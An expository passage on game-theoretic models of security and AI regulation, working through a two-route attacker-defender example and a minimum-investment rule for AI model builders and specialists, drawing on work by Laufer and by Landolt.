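These results are theoretical and use no data. Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when several specialists compete, and they note that adapting an AI model can make it less safe, a possibility their game excludes. A regulator would also find it hard to tell whether a proposed minimum was weak, because that depends on what the firms would do without the rule (0.5 in the example), which nobody can observe once the rule exists.

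### What it costs to add a player

For the chance model of the two routes, the company needed one number, the 80%, which it could get by counting past attacks. If it models an attacker instead, it has to specify what each kind of attack is worth to the attacker, what the attacker can see, and how well the attacker chooses, none of which it can look up.

The calculation for the two routes assumed that attackers want to do as much damage as possible and find both routes equally easy. Suppose instead that route B requires an extra 40 in time and equipment from an attacker, measured in the same units as the damage. The attacker then stays on A unless the company guards it more than 75% of the time. If the company guards A just under 75% of the time, the attacker stays there and the company loses about 40 per attack, compared with 60 if it guards both routes equally.

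If the company is wrong about the extra cost, and B is as easy as A, the attacker switches to B and the company loses 80. Guarding A 75% of the time is therefore worthwhile only if the company is more than 50% sure of its guess. If the company guards each route half the time, it loses 60 whatever the attacker wants, so this is the natural choice when it has no idea how large the extra cost is.

The results for firms also depend on payoffs that the modeler has to guess. Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist who drops out earns nothing, so it will stay in even if the builder invests as little as 0.04. If the specialist could earn 0.15 elsewhere, the builder would have to invest about 0.18 to keep it in under the 0.4 rule. The builder would then earn less by cutting back than by not cutting back, so the rule would no longer backfire. Only a minimum between about 0.44 and 0.5 would still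 backfire.

Landolt and colleagues avoid guessing the attacker's costs by assuming there are none. They point out that this gives an upper limit on the harm, since a real attacker with costs would attack less. But as with worst-case Nature, planning for the most harmful attacker can be too cautious. In the two-route example, the company accepts a loss of 60 when it could have lost only 40.

When the company guards A just under 75% of the time, the attacker barely prefers A, so a small misjudgement by the attacker could send the attack to B, where the company loses 80. Guarding A 70% of the time allows for such mistakes. The company then loses 44 instead of 40 if its guess is right, and the attacker still prefers A as long as the extra cost of B is at least 32.
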